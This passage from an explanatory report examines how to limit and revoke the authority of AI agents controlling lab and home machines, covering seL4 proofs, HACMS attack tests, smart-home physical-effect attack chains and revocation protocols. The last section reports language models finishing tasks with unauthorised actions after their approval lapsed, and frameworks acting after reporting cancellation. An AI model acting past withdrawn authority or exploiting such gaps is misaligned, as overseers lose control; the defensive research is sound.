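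That proof doesn't guarantee that the arm's controller will meet its deadlines, because that also depends on how long each operation takes. Heiser's group has calculated upper limits on the time the kernel's own operations take, first on an old Arm design and recently on open-source RISC-V processors. Someone still has to establish the 3 ms for the control loop. In an award talk in May, Heiser (2026) said that seL4 provably isolates memory but provides only "some degree of temporal isolation".

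### What the proofs establish

Elkaduwe and colleagues adapted the take-grant argument to seL4 and checked the proof by computer. seL4 has no "take" right, so rights spread only through grants, and a program needs a capability for free memory before it can create anything. They proved that the take-grant result still holds for seL4, so programs not connected by a chain of grants can never leak capabilities to each other.

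The second theorem is that a group of connected programs, including members that don't exist yet, can never increase its combined authority over anything that exists now.

These theorems are about a simplified model, so they don't rule out programming mistakes in the real kernel. In 2009 the seL4 team finished a separate proof that the C code follows the kernel's specification. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 8,500 lines of code.

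Connecting the security argument to the code was harder. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues report that two earlier attempts had difficulty showing that seL4 follows the take-grant rules, because a single kernel call can combine several take-grant steps, and a capability that one step needs may have moved or disappeared during the step before.

Sewell and colleagues used a fixed map of permitted access instead. An engineer gives each part of the system a label, such as "heating agent" or "heater driver", and draws arrows for what each label may do to the others. The map must cover every right that the programs actually have at the start. If it also meets certain conditions, two things are true of any kernel call a program makes:

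- Integrity: the call changes only what the map allows that program to change.
- Authority confinement: after the call, all the programs' rights are still within the map.

The same limits hold after any number of calls, as long as the map meets the conditions for every program that makes a call. The engineer doesn't have to read the programs' code, so the theorem applies to an AI agent as well as to a simple driver. The proof took about ten person-months, and the team found nothing in seL4 that broke integrity.

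One condition is a serious obstacle to lending, because it requires two programs to have the same label if one can send capabilities to the other in messages. The theorem then limits what the two can do together, but not what either can do to the other. If the planning agent can send the heating agent new rights while the cell is running, the theorem treats the two agents as one program. Sewell and colleagues saw no strong reason to forbid a trusted program from sending rights to an untrusted one within the map, but found this case "intricate and difficult" to state.

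The system in the paper's example avoids the problem with a small trusted manager. The system connects a terminal to one of two secret networks through a router, which is a large, untrusted copy of Linux. When the user changes network, the manager destroys the router and starts a fresh one, so no router ever has access to both networks. The manager has too much power for the theorem to cover it, so somebody has to verify its code separately.

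A laboratory could do the same. The planning agent would ask the manager to lend the arm, and the manager would check the request against a written rule and put the capability directly into the transport agent's table. The two agents could then keep separate labels. But each loan might require a new map, so an engineer would have to show in advance that every map the manager could produce was safe.

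### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists conditions that the proofs don't check, and the Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds requirements for setting up the system. The examples here apply these conditions and requirements to the laboratory cell.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as its model predicts. | Radiation changes a value in the kernel's memory. |
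| Some unproved code is correct, including about 340 lines of assembly on Arm and 1,200 lines of start-up code. | The kernel starts with a damaged table. |
| Devices that write to memory directly do so safely. | A camera overwrites the kernel. |
| Drivers don't write to registers in ways that halt the computer. | A faulty heater driver stops the whole cell. |
| The initial rights match the intended ones. | An installer gives the heating agent the fan's frame. |

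Cameras and network cards often copy data directly into memory without involving the processor. A developer explained on the seL4 mailing list that seL4 can't generally prevent this. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict each device to its own part of memory. Without one, the laboratory has to trust the device and its driver, or give programs no access to such devices. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions takes the IOMMU into account, so the proofs don't cover the protection that a robot with a camera depends on.

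The proofs also apply only to a single processor core. Some versions have a verified start-up program that reads a written description of the initial rights and sets them up to match. The program can't check whether the description specifies what the chemist wanted.

The seL4 Foundation reports that no functional-correctness defects have been found in the verified code since 2009, though small ones have been found in every kind of unverified code. The July 2026 release fixed a fault that could crash the kernel even in verified Armv7 versions. Under certain conditions, a program could request a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The proofs assumed that cache operations were correct, so they did not rule this out. The program needed unusually broad rights over memory, so most simple systems weren't exposed. But if the kernel crashed while the arm was moving, every agent would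 lose control at once.

Later in 2026, the seL4 developers audited code that the proofs don't cover and fixed more problems, several of which Anthropic had reported, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

### The aircraft tests

The best-known tests of this approach on moving machines came from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its teams used mathematical methods to rebuild vehicle software, and professional attackers then tried to take control of the vehicles.

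One vehicle was a small quadcopter. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, reported that the attackers had six weeks to study the full source code of the rebuilt software and found no security flaws. The team had also rewritten flight software in a language designed to rule out memory errors, so this result isn't evidence for seL4 alone.

The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter whose mission computer originally ran Linux. Heiser describes how the team converted it in three steps:

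1. They put the existing Linux system into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This didn't improve security, but it gave them a working starting point.
2. They moved the camera software, which they trusted least, into a second virtual machine and made the network software a separate program.
3. They moved the other critical modules and the untrusted GPS software into separate programs and removed the original virtual machine. Only the camera software still ran on Linux.

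The attackers had easily broken into the original system. Kevin Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Quanta Magazine, 2016) reports that for the later test they started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer and again had six weeks. They could do what they liked inside the Linux system but couldn't get from there into the rest of the computer. The team was confident enough to demonstrate an attack during a flight. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone", and nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

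These are good results against skilled attackers, though the attackers may have missed a flaw. They are evidence about dividing control, but not about transferring it. The helicopter's software used CAmkES, a framework that fixes all the programs and their connections in advance, so no program lent another a new right in flight.

The attackers also started in software that had no right to steer. An AI agent flying the helicopter would have that right, and isolating it from other programs wouldn't stop it from flying into a hillside.

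### Commands that carry a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the stronger proposal that hardware should act only on commands that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a written safety specification. Finding the proof might be very hard, but a small, simple program could check it. An AI system could find the proof, and nobody would have to trust the system, because even a very capable one can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

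In the laboratory, the specification might require a sample to stay below 60 °C. To heat the block to 80 °C for four minutes, the heating agent would have to prove that the sample wouldn't reach 60 °C in that time. The gateway would check the proof before passing on the command.

Cost used to be a strong objection to anything like this, but it is becoming weaker. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs. Verifying seL4 had taken 20 person-years. (Heiser's figure of 11 leaves out frameworks that other projects could reuse.)

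The new proofs are often narrower than seL4's. For one RISC-V library, they show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But proofs that take less work could be very useful for gateways and drivers, which are often only a few hundred lines long and which the kernel's own proofs don't cover.

Andrew Dickson raised a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof gives certainty about symbols, and is only as good as the model that connects them to the world. Many of the dangers people worry about most are too complex to model in enough detail, and the starting conditions can be just as hard to measure accurately. If the flask holds half as much liquid as the heating agent's model assumes, the sample can overheat even though the proof is valid. seL4's developers likewise accept that their own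 work will always rest on "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world".

Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with David Dalrymple and others, allows the model to include its own uncertainty. The heating agent could prove that the sample stays below 60 °C for any volume between 10 and 50 ml, so nobody would have to know the exact volume, though the agent might have to heat more slowly.

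This answer is convincing for a heating block, because engineers understand heat flow well and can add a generous margin. It is much less convincing for an arm that works near people. If the model allows for everything a person might do next, staying still may be the only command that can be proved safe, and even that may not be safe if the arm is holding a flask of hot acid.

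## Physical effects that link rights granted separately

Suppose the laboratory buys a second heating block and plugs it into the same electrical circuit as the first. Each block can draw 2,000 watts, which is the most the circuit can safely supply. One agent has the right to use the first block at full power, and another agent has the same right to the second. An seL4 kernel can keep the two drivers apart and a gateway can check every command, but if both agents heat at full power, the blocks draw 4,000 watts, twice the safe limit. Neither agent has exceeded its right, and either right would be safe on its own.

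### Safe combinations of commands

The first agent uses a fraction u₁ of the power the circuit can supply, and the second agent uses a fraction u₂. The pair (u₁, u₂) is a joint command. The safe set contains every joint command that the machines can carry out without harm. Here, those are the pairs where neither number is negative and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle.

If one gateway lets the first agent use anything up to b₁ and another independently lets the second use anything up to b₂, the agents can produce every pair within those limits, including (b₁, b₂). These pairs form a rectangle or, with more agents, a box with one dimension for each agent. Independent grants are safe only if the whole box lies inside the safe set. When the safety constraint is that total use must not exceed 1, it is enough to check the corner where every agent uses its maximum, so the limits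 must add up to at most 1.

Any such box leaves out part of the safe set, and the loss grows quickly with the number of agents:

1. For n agents, the safe set has a volume of 1/n!, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. That gives 1/2 for the triangle and 1/6 for three agents.
2. The volume of the box is the product of the limits. If the limits add up to 1, their product is largest when they are equal, so each agent gets 1/n and the box has a volume of 1/nⁿ.
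3. The best box therefore keeps n!/nⁿ of the safe set.

| Agents | Limit for each | Share of safe combinations kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 22% |
| 4 | 25% | 9% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.04% |

These percentages give every safe combination equal weight, though the combinations are rarely equally useful. Splitting the power equally among four agents restricts none of them if each needs a quarter, but it prevents an agent that needs 60% for ten minutes from doing its job, even when the other three blocks are off. Splitting the power 70/30 between two agents keeps only 42% of the safe set, but it may still be the better choice if one block is much larger.

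The loss depends on how many processes hold the rights, not on the number of devices. One process with the rights to all four blocks could use the whole safe set. But a single mistake or planted instruction could then affect all four blocks, which is what dividing the rights is meant to prevent.

Some safe sets depend on something other than a total. Two arms may each reach the middle of the bench safely, but not at the same time, so independent grants have to reserve the middle for one arm or keep both out. Heating a solvent may be safe only while the extractor fan runs fast enough. Upper limits on the heater and fan aren't enough here because they allow a fan speed of zero, so the right to control the fan must also include a minimum speed.

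A narrower right isn't always safer. Suppose the planning agent lends out the fan with a limit of half speed. If clearing the fumes takes more than that, even a careful borrower can't do it. Narrowing the rights preserves safety if every action they originally allowed was safe, but not if safety depended on somebody choosing well among those actions.

The safe set can also change from minute to minute. A heating block can heat up quickly without harm when it is empty, but not when it holds a nearly dry flask. A gateway that compares each command with a fixed limit has to use one that is safe in the machine's worst possible state.

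### Fixed shares, coordinators and limiters

With fixed shares, each gateway enforces its own agent's limit without communicating with the others, so the arrangement keeps working when the network fails. The laboratory has to trust the gateways and whoever calculated the shares, who must have known about everything on the circuit. If a technician plugs in a kettle, the calculation is wrong and none of the gateways can detect it. Somebody also has to redo the calculation whenever an agent starts a helper with a share of its own.

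A coordinator is a program that tracks all the shares and reallocates them on request. It can give one agent 60% and another 40% while the other two are idle, so the agents can use the whole safe set. Power becomes available again as soon as a block stops drawing it, unlike the twelve heating cycles, which agents could use up.

Before the coordinator raises one agent's share, it has to lower another's and confirm that the block has reduced its power. Otherwise both agents briefly hold the larger share. If the confirmation never arrives, the coordinator has to wait, but short leases limit how long.

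Wei and Xiong prove that a shared record, such as Schrock's store of budgets, can keep a total within its limit however many agents draw on it at once. The proof assumes that the accounting is honest, that no other request can interrupt a reservation, and that gateways refuse commands when they can't reach the record.

They also describe how somebody can get around the limit by splitting a goal into n tasks, each with its own full budget. Together the tasks get n times the limit unless one record covers them all. The same could happen by accident on the laboratory's circuit. If two research groups each run a coordinator that allocates 2,000 watts, the wiring can overheat even when both coordinators work perfectly.

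A physical limiter acts on the total itself. A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is too high, whether the cause is an AI agent, a forged token or another appliance. The laboratory has to trust the breaker's rating and mechanism, and all the current has to pass through the breaker. Cutting the power also has to be safe. If the fan is on the same circuit as the blocks, it stops when they do, and the fumes stay in the room. An agent can also deliberately overload the circuit to stop everybody else's work. A limiter is harder to build for two arms on one bench, because no single wire carries their combined positions.

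| Remedy | What agents can use | What the laboratory must trust | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | the best box, n!/nⁿ of the safe set for a shared total | the gateways and the calculation of the shares | a load that nobody counted |
| Coordinator | the whole safe set | the gateways, the coordinator, its messages and its list of loads | two coordinators for one circuit |
| Physical limiter | the whole safe set, until it trips | the limiter, its position and the safety of stopping | it stops the fan as well |

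A laboratory can use a coordinator for normal work, fall back to fixed shares of 1/n when agents cannot reach the coordinator, and keep a breaker as a backup for both. In the fallback, agents with more than 1/n must reduce their shares to that level before the others may raise theirs to it.

All this assumes somebody knows which effects add up. A wiring diagram shows this for electricity, but nobody draws a diagram of which devices warm the room, make noise or trigger each other's sensors. Researchers have studied those links mostly in smart homes.

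### Smart-home apps with more rights than they needed

The early studies concern ordinary apps and were done well before language models could operate a home. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined Samsung's SmartThings, a platform on which outside developers' apps controlled locks, alarms and heaters. The study analysed the source code of 499 apps and 132 device handlers, the programs that connect the platform to each type of device.

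SmartThings divided rights into named groups of commands, which it called capabilities, although they were not unforgeable references. The group for locks contained both "lock" and "unlock", so an app that only needed to lock the door at night also received the right to unlock it.

A second, worse flaw was that an app that asked for one group of commands on a device received every group the device supported. If a resident let a battery monitor check the battery in the front-door lock, the monitor could also operate the lock. Fernandes and colleagues found that 55% of the apps did not use all the commands in the groups they requested, and that 42% received groups they had neither requested nor used. In many cases, the developers could not have avoided this. Another 68 apps would have been hard to fix without breaking something, because their extra features relied on rights they had never requested.

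The researchers also built four attacks. In one, they used an existing app to plant a new entry code in a door lock, although the app had never requested the right to set codes. In another, they set off a false fire alarm by faking a message from a sensor. The attacking app had no right to control the alarm, but a legitimate app with that right reacted to the message.

For *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed 425 people in the United States online about what they would want to permit. Each participant considered one of 22 actions, such as playing music or deleting a lock's log, and decided whether each of six kinds of people, from a spouse to a neighbour, should be able to do it always, sometimes or never.

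Participants' answers differed sharply between actions on the same device. For a voice assistant, an average of 32.5% would never let the other person play music, while 59.7% would never let them order things online. For a smart lock, 25.6% would never let the person answer the door (leaving out young children), but 76.8% would never let them delete the log. A single right covering every action on the lock is therefore too coarse for what people want.

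Many answers also depended on what was happening in the house. Two thirds of participants would sometimes let a babysitter answer the doorbell, typically because the parents would be out. The rule about the heater and the fan is similar, because whether one action is acceptable depends on something else.

Only about 19 people judged each action, and many of them had to imagine owning the device. The survey was also about household members and visitors, not programs. It is still good evidence for granting rights by action, and the SmartThings results show what can happen when a platform doesn't grant them this way.

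### A heater that opens a window

Exact rights would have stopped the battery monitor from opening the door, but they would not stop an agent from using a physical effect to trigger somebody else's program. Suppose an agent's only right is to set the living-room heater to at most 28 °C. A separate program has the right to a motorised window and opens it whenever the room is above 26 °C.

1. The agent sets the heater to 28 °C.
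2. The gateway compares this with the agent's limit and accepts the command.
3. The room warms up, and the thermometer reports 26.1 °C.
4. The window program opens the window.

The agent has no permission to use the window but has acquired some authority over it. If an outsider hijacks the agent while the family is away, a burglar can climb in.

The window program is a confused deputy, but Hardy's remedy of passing a capability with each request doesn't work here, because warm air can't carry a capability. The thermometer's reading doesn't show who warmed the room, and banning messages between the two programs would make no difference.

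The family could lower the agent's limit to 25 °C, but this would fail if the oven or the afternoon sun added another two degrees. Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, suggest adding a condition to the window rule so that the window opens only if a sensor also detects somebody at home. This is a better fix, as long as nothing else in the house can trigger the sensor.

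The example also shows how much some formal guarantees depend on a complete list of effects. Wei and Xiong prove that no effect outside a grant can occur if a gateway checks every command and has a correct description of everything the command can cause, including changes made by other parties. In this house, a description of "set heater to 28 °C" that mentions only heat is wrong, so the proof doesn't apply. Somebody has to find the window rule before a correct description can be written.

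### Finding the chains

Ding and Hu built IoTMon, a tool to look for such chains in 185 official SmartThings apps. It analyzes each app's code to find its triggers and actions, and the app's written description to infer which physical quantities are probably involved. It then links two apps if one changes a quantity that the other reacts to.

Ding and Hu could extract usable rules from 135 of the apps. The tool found 162 distinct chains among those apps and rated 48 of them as risky. Ding and Hu checked these by hand and agreed that 37 were risky. In one of the chains the tool rated most dangerous, a toaster's smoke could trigger an app that controlled the alarm, windows and locks.

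These chains could exist in a home with all the right apps and devices. The tool matches words and doesn't measure anything, so it can't determine whether a particular heater would warm a particular sensor enough. It placed an app called "coffee after shower" under humidity. Many of its false alarms came from apps that control a "switch", which might turn on a lamp or a heater.

Such counts also depend on the method. Ding and Hu's tool found 570 chains through temperature, but only 25 after they removed duplicates. *IoTGaze* (2020) lists 127 through temperature, 17 through smoke and 13 through motion. None of these numbers measures how often a chain causes trouble in a real home.

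Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, went further and tested chains in a real house with 14 devices they could switch on, six sensors and 39 popular apps. They turned on each device by itself for 30 minutes and recorded every sensor's readings. They used these readings to adjust a model of how effects such as heat, sound and light spread through the house, then searched the model for times when the apps could start devices and break a safety rule.

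The search found 16 violations, and all 16 occurred when the researchers repeated them in the house. The most alarming involved a robot vacuum cleaner. One app started it when the residents left, and another unlocked the patio door when a sensor detected motion. The vacuum's movement therefore unlocked the door of an empty house. (It would probably defeat Ding and Hu's extra condition for the window too, if the "somebody at home" sensor worked by detecting motion.)

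Three of the violations occurred only when several devices ran at once. The air conditioner, washing machine and dryer were each too quiet to trigger the sound sensor, but together they set off three apps, one of which called the user. Decibels are logarithmic, so three appliances that each produce 60 decibels at the sensor produce about 64.8 together. A sensor with a threshold of 64 would therefore react to all three but not to any two. Checking the appliances one at a time or in pairs would miss this combined effect.

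Tests in the house confirmed a chain in which the vacuum's motion turned on the heater and the heat turned on a light. This chain is similar to the heater-and-window example that both groups of researchers use, which the tests didn't cover because none of the 14 devices was a motorised window.

Ozmen and colleagues calculated that earlier tools, including IoTMon, could have found at most two of the 16 violations. This comparison favours their method, because 14 of the 16 broke rules about unintended effects that the team itself had introduced. The 18 false alarms they attribute to IoTMon are stronger evidence for it. For example, IoTMon would link the oven to the temperature sensor, although the oven alone didn't warm the sensor enough to matter.

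The results also depended on the position of the devices. When the researchers moved the television, the light sensor and the sound sensor, three of the physical links behind the violations disappeared and two new ones appeared. Moving a sensor closer to the dryer could therefore make a safe access policy unsafe.

Adding conditions to the apps' code prevented 14 of the 16 violations, while moving devices apart or removing an app prevented all 16. Blocking dangerous actions as they happen would be harder, because a system can't always distinguish a person's movement from a vacuum cleaner's. Blocking can also be dangerous, for example if it keeps a door locked during a fire.

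### Language models in the smart home

A language model can look for these chains, but it needs information that the rules don't contain. In *SHACR*, Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026) tested this on 203 automation rules across 70 apartments, giving a model a graph of where each device was and what it physically affected. One link might record that a running vacuum triggers the motion sensor in the hall.

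They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported conflicts that were real with the share of real conflicts that the model reported. The model scored 0.59 from the rules alone and 0.79 with the graph. Adding a few worked examples raised the score with the graph to 0.95 but barely helped without it. The model mainly lacked knowledge of the building, which it could not infer from the rules.

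The graph detects only the links that somebody has entered. The apartments also averaged only about three rules each, so long chains were unlikely. SHACR requires a person to approve each repair, so its model can advise on the home but not control it.

In *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026), language models do operate the devices, but only in a simulation. The models play the residents of a home with a heater, an air conditioner, a window, a vent and three other devices. The simulation gives them the time, temperature and humidity, and they decide what to switch on. A checker then checks whether ten rules are followed. For example, the heater and air conditioner must never run together, and the window must be closed when everybody is out. The simulation uses six years of data.

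The design suits the question, because a model can break a rule through a series of choices that each look reasonable. But the models tested, Vicuna and Llama 2, are far behind current ones. One of the sample answers Li and colleagues gave them puts the temperature at 0 °C and, two devices later, at 16 °C. A single model also controls every device in the simulation, so the study can't show what happens when control is divided among several agents.

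### From a house to a laboratory

Ozmen and colleagues' house proves that these chains happen, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere. More generally, Zhu and Cai say that controlled physical experiments can establish that something is feasible in one apparatus but tend not to cover rare hazards, long unattended operation or whether the result carries over to other instruments.

The method would also be hard to use in a factory. Testing 14 devices for 30 minutes each took seven hours, so testing 1,000 actuators would take 500. Everything else would have to be switched off during the tests, and staff would have to repeat them whenever somebody moved a machine. Operators of a chemical plant would not open a valve for half an hour just to see which sensors react.

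Searching the model also gets harder as the number of commands grows. In one version of their search, Ozmen and colleagues tried seven possible starting times for each command, which gives 2,401 combinations for four commands and about 282 million for ten. Their faster method samples the combinations and moves towards dangerous ones. If it finds a violation, engineers have an example they can test, but finding none in 100 attempts doesn't prove that the system is safe.

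Factories and laboratories have some advantages over homes. The machines are mostly bolted down, engineers know how much power and heat they produce, and somebody is usually responsible for the whole room. But they also have physical links that no list of smart-home chains would include. The house's sensors covered temperature, humidity, light, sound, motion and smoke. In a laboratory, a draught from the extractor fan can disturb a sensitive balance, and a program that adds powder until the balance shows 5 grams then adds the wrong amount.

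AI agents create a further problem for static analysis, which reads the rules in a program's code. A language model has no list of triggers and actions to read, and it may write new scripts after the analysis is done. An engineer can use Miller and Shapiro's cautious assumption that a program may do anything it has permission to do, but the analysis will flag many combinations of actions that no sensible agent would choose.

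Any analysis will miss some chains of effects, so it makes sense to measure the dangerous result directly where possible. A vapour detector that switches off both heating blocks will work even if nobody foresaw how the fumes would build up. It must leave the fan running, though, because the blocks stay hot for a while.

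## Withdrawing a right while the machine is moving

Suppose the transport agent is carrying a flask of hot acid when the chemist learns that planted text has changed the flask's destination. She withdraws the agent's right to the arm. The arm must stop obeying the agent and come to rest somewhere harmless with the flask upright. *ARC-2* (2026), a framework for keeping AI systems compliant with safety rules, criticises governance schemes that treat these two steps as the same event. A gateway can start refusing the agent's commands within milliseconds, but bringing the arm to rest may take seconds and requires further movement.

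### Four ways to withdraw a right

A lender can withdraw a right by switching off a forwarder, letting the right expire, putting it on a revocation list, or cancelling everything derived from an earlier grant.

With the kind of forwarder Miller and colleagues described, revocation takes as long as the switch-off message takes to arrive, and a lender that has lost its connection can't send that message. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested a related design on AI agents that write code. The agent gets a temporary handle for each resource, and a monitor rejects the handle once the subtask that needed it has ended. The monitor rejected all ten attempts to reuse a handle afterwards, while a comparison system with the same grants but no revocation allowed all ten.

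A right with an expiry time ends without any message, but the lender may have to wait for whatever time is left on it.

The gateway can check each capability against a revocation list, which records the capabilities that have been withdrawn. A withdrawal takes effect when the gateway gets the updated list, so the designer has to decide what the gateway does if its list is out of date. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) specifies signed, numbered updates and has the gateway refuse high-consequence actions when it can't get a fresh update.

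seL4 can use its derivation tree to cancel every right derived from a grant, including those that borrowers lent onward. But this can remove too much. If the planning agent and a safety officer have each lent the heating agent the right to read the fan's speed, cancelling the planning agent's loans should leave the officer's in place. *VERA* (2026) requires that when a lender withdraws a particular loan, a program with another valid chain of loans keeps its right.

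Commands already waiting in a queue need separate treatment. In *NavGPT-3* (2026), a design for robot navigation, the permission to move has a version number that rises whenever the system withdraws or replaces the permission. Each command carries the version number that was current when the system issued it. The robot therefore ignores commands issued before a withdrawal, even if the same program has since received a new permission.

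In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) compared how many calls a simulated program could still make after its right was withdrawn. The program made 100 calls per unit of time.

| Method | Most calls possible after withdrawal | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice sent at once | speed × network delay | 500 |
| Check on use | speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| Lease | speed × length of lease | 6,000 |
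| Right to 50 calls before renewal | 50 | 50 |

All ten runs of each simulation gave the same result, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real systems.

Limiting the number of calls works well for fast software, because a faster program uses up its calls sooner. But the limit protects people near a machine only if each command causes little movement. Fifty commands that each move an arm by at most 1 cm can move it half a metre at most. A single command to swing an excavator round and empty its bucket can keep the machine moving for more than ten seconds.

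### How far the machine travels

A machine moving at speed v travels a distance vt in the t seconds before it starts to brake. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it travels another v²/2a, so the total is:

d = vt + v²/2a

A mobile robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² travels 0.25 m while braking. If it needs 0.21 s to detect the withdrawal and respond, it travels another 0.21 m before braking, so it stops after 0.46 m. If it has to wait for a 2 s lease to lapse, it stops after 2.25 m.

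| Speed | Distance with a 0.21 s response | Distance with a 2 s lease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.17 m | 1.06 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.46 m | 2.25 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.42 m | 5.00 m |

Better brakes would barely help the robot that waits for its lease to expire, because it covers most of the distance before it starts braking. To stop within 0.46 m under a 2 s lease, it could travel at only about 0.22 m/s.

Leases designed for software can be much longer. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes that an agent's credentials should work only together with a recent signed signal from its parent, the agent that created it. When the parent stops sending signals, all its descendants lose access without being messaged individually. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the agent at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. Under the settings Deochake recommends,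 with a signal every 10 seconds, the delay can reach 40 seconds. That is much shorter than the lifetime of a one-hour token, but the robot in the example could travel 40 m in that time.

### When a short lease stops the wrong machine

A shorter lease reduces the distance but makes it more likely that a lost message will stop a machine that is working properly. A gateway can't distinguish a parent that somebody has shut down from one whose signals aren't getting through.

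Deochake simulated 100 agents on a network that lost 10% of the signals. When credentials needed a signal at most 10 seconds old, the gateway wrongly refused 1.11% of attempts. Allowing signals up to 30 seconds old reduced this to 0.15%. An agent that presented its credentials every ten seconds would get about four false refusals an hour under the 10-second limit and about one every two hours under the 30-second limit. Sending each signal by two routes reduced the rate under the 30-second limit to 0.01%.

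A complete network failure is worse, because all the leases lapse at about the same time, including any lease on the extractor fan, which has to keep running.

Withdrawing a right is harder when agents belong to many organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which work poorly for long-running agents.

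A laboratory can reduce both risks by sending a notice for ordinary withdrawals and keeping a lease as a backup in case the notice is lost. It can also use a very short lease between the gateway and the motor controller, which share a cable, and a longer one between the gateway and a distant agent. A stale Spot lease, by contrast, may keep working until another program requests control of the robot. The consequences of a false alarm depend mostly on what the machine does when the lease lapses. If the arm sets the flask down gently, the laboratory loses a minute, but if the arm goes limp, somebody may get burned.

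### Work that outlives the cancellation

A withdrawal can fail even after a server acknowledges it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways on a cloud network and two servers that each passed withdrawals on to four gateways. They then blocked the link between one server and its gateways. The server still acknowledged and stored each withdrawal, so the sender saw a success. But its four gateways kept accepting the old right, and 112 of 225 calls took effect.

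The result was the same in all 30 repetitions because the researchers had routed exactly 112 calls through the cut-off gateways, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. Liu and colleagues would count a withdrawal as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the right and separate observations over a set period have found no forbidden effects. For an arm, someone would also have to confirm that it had stopped moving.

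Agent software can also report a cancellation too early. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six frameworks for building agents. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. In most of them, this happened when the action ran on a separate thread that the cancellation didn't interrupt. A laboratory pump could therefore keep dispensing after the screen showed "cancelled".

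The approval controls had a similar gap. If an agent requested two actions in the same step and one needed a person's approval, five of the six frameworks carried out the other while waiting. The sixth has no approval step before an action. With live language models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a more natural set of tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap didn't appear.

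Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must admit each action before the machine carries it out. After an operator cancels a run, SoundGate refuses anything the run submits. Provided that no action could bypass it, SoundGate blocked every failure Khan had measured and added about 1 ms per action. But it can't recall an action it has already admitted. If it admits "dispense 5 ml" just before the cancellation, the pump will dispense 5 ml unless something else stops it.

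A delegated right can survive in still more places. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how a remote program can act on a queued message after somebody has stopped the original agent and withdrawn its token. Their protocol has two main steps. A "cut" stops the issuer from creating new rights under the old grant, and a "fence" at each gateway blocks actions that still rely on it. The intended result, which they call root-scoped quiescence, is that no program, message or scheduled job can use the old grant to cause a new effect. A program with a second, independent grant can continue once the system has explicitly switched it to that grant.

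To separate the effects of these steps, they tried them on an action that was already scheduled:

| Intervention | Late actions that got through |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cut only | 1 of 1 |
| Cut and fence | 0 of 2 |

All 17 of Zhu and Wang's test cases came out as expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that they had altered to break the protocol's rules. These were small scripted tests without any outside services. The protocol usefully reports "indeterminate" when a gateway can't prove that its fence is in place, so it never treats a timeout as success. Zhu and Wang exclude physical effects from their guarantee, so a certificate of quiescence could be valid while the arm was still moving.

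*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a simpler rule called commit-time authorization. The system must check authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the action take effect. Any earlier check leaves a gap in which somebody can withdraw the approval. The paper collects 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the program did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script.

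Santos-Grueiro also studied whether agents stop by themselves when they lose an approval. Five language models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The figures show how often the model completed the task with an unauthorised action.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change |
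|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |

(The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some of the requests.) Telling an agent at once that it has lost a right is clearly worthwhile, since the stronger models almost always stopped when told. Expecting agents to check for themselves is less reliable. When they could look up the current status but got no notice, GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up in 34 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. A gateway still has to refuse the command in case the agent doesn't stop.

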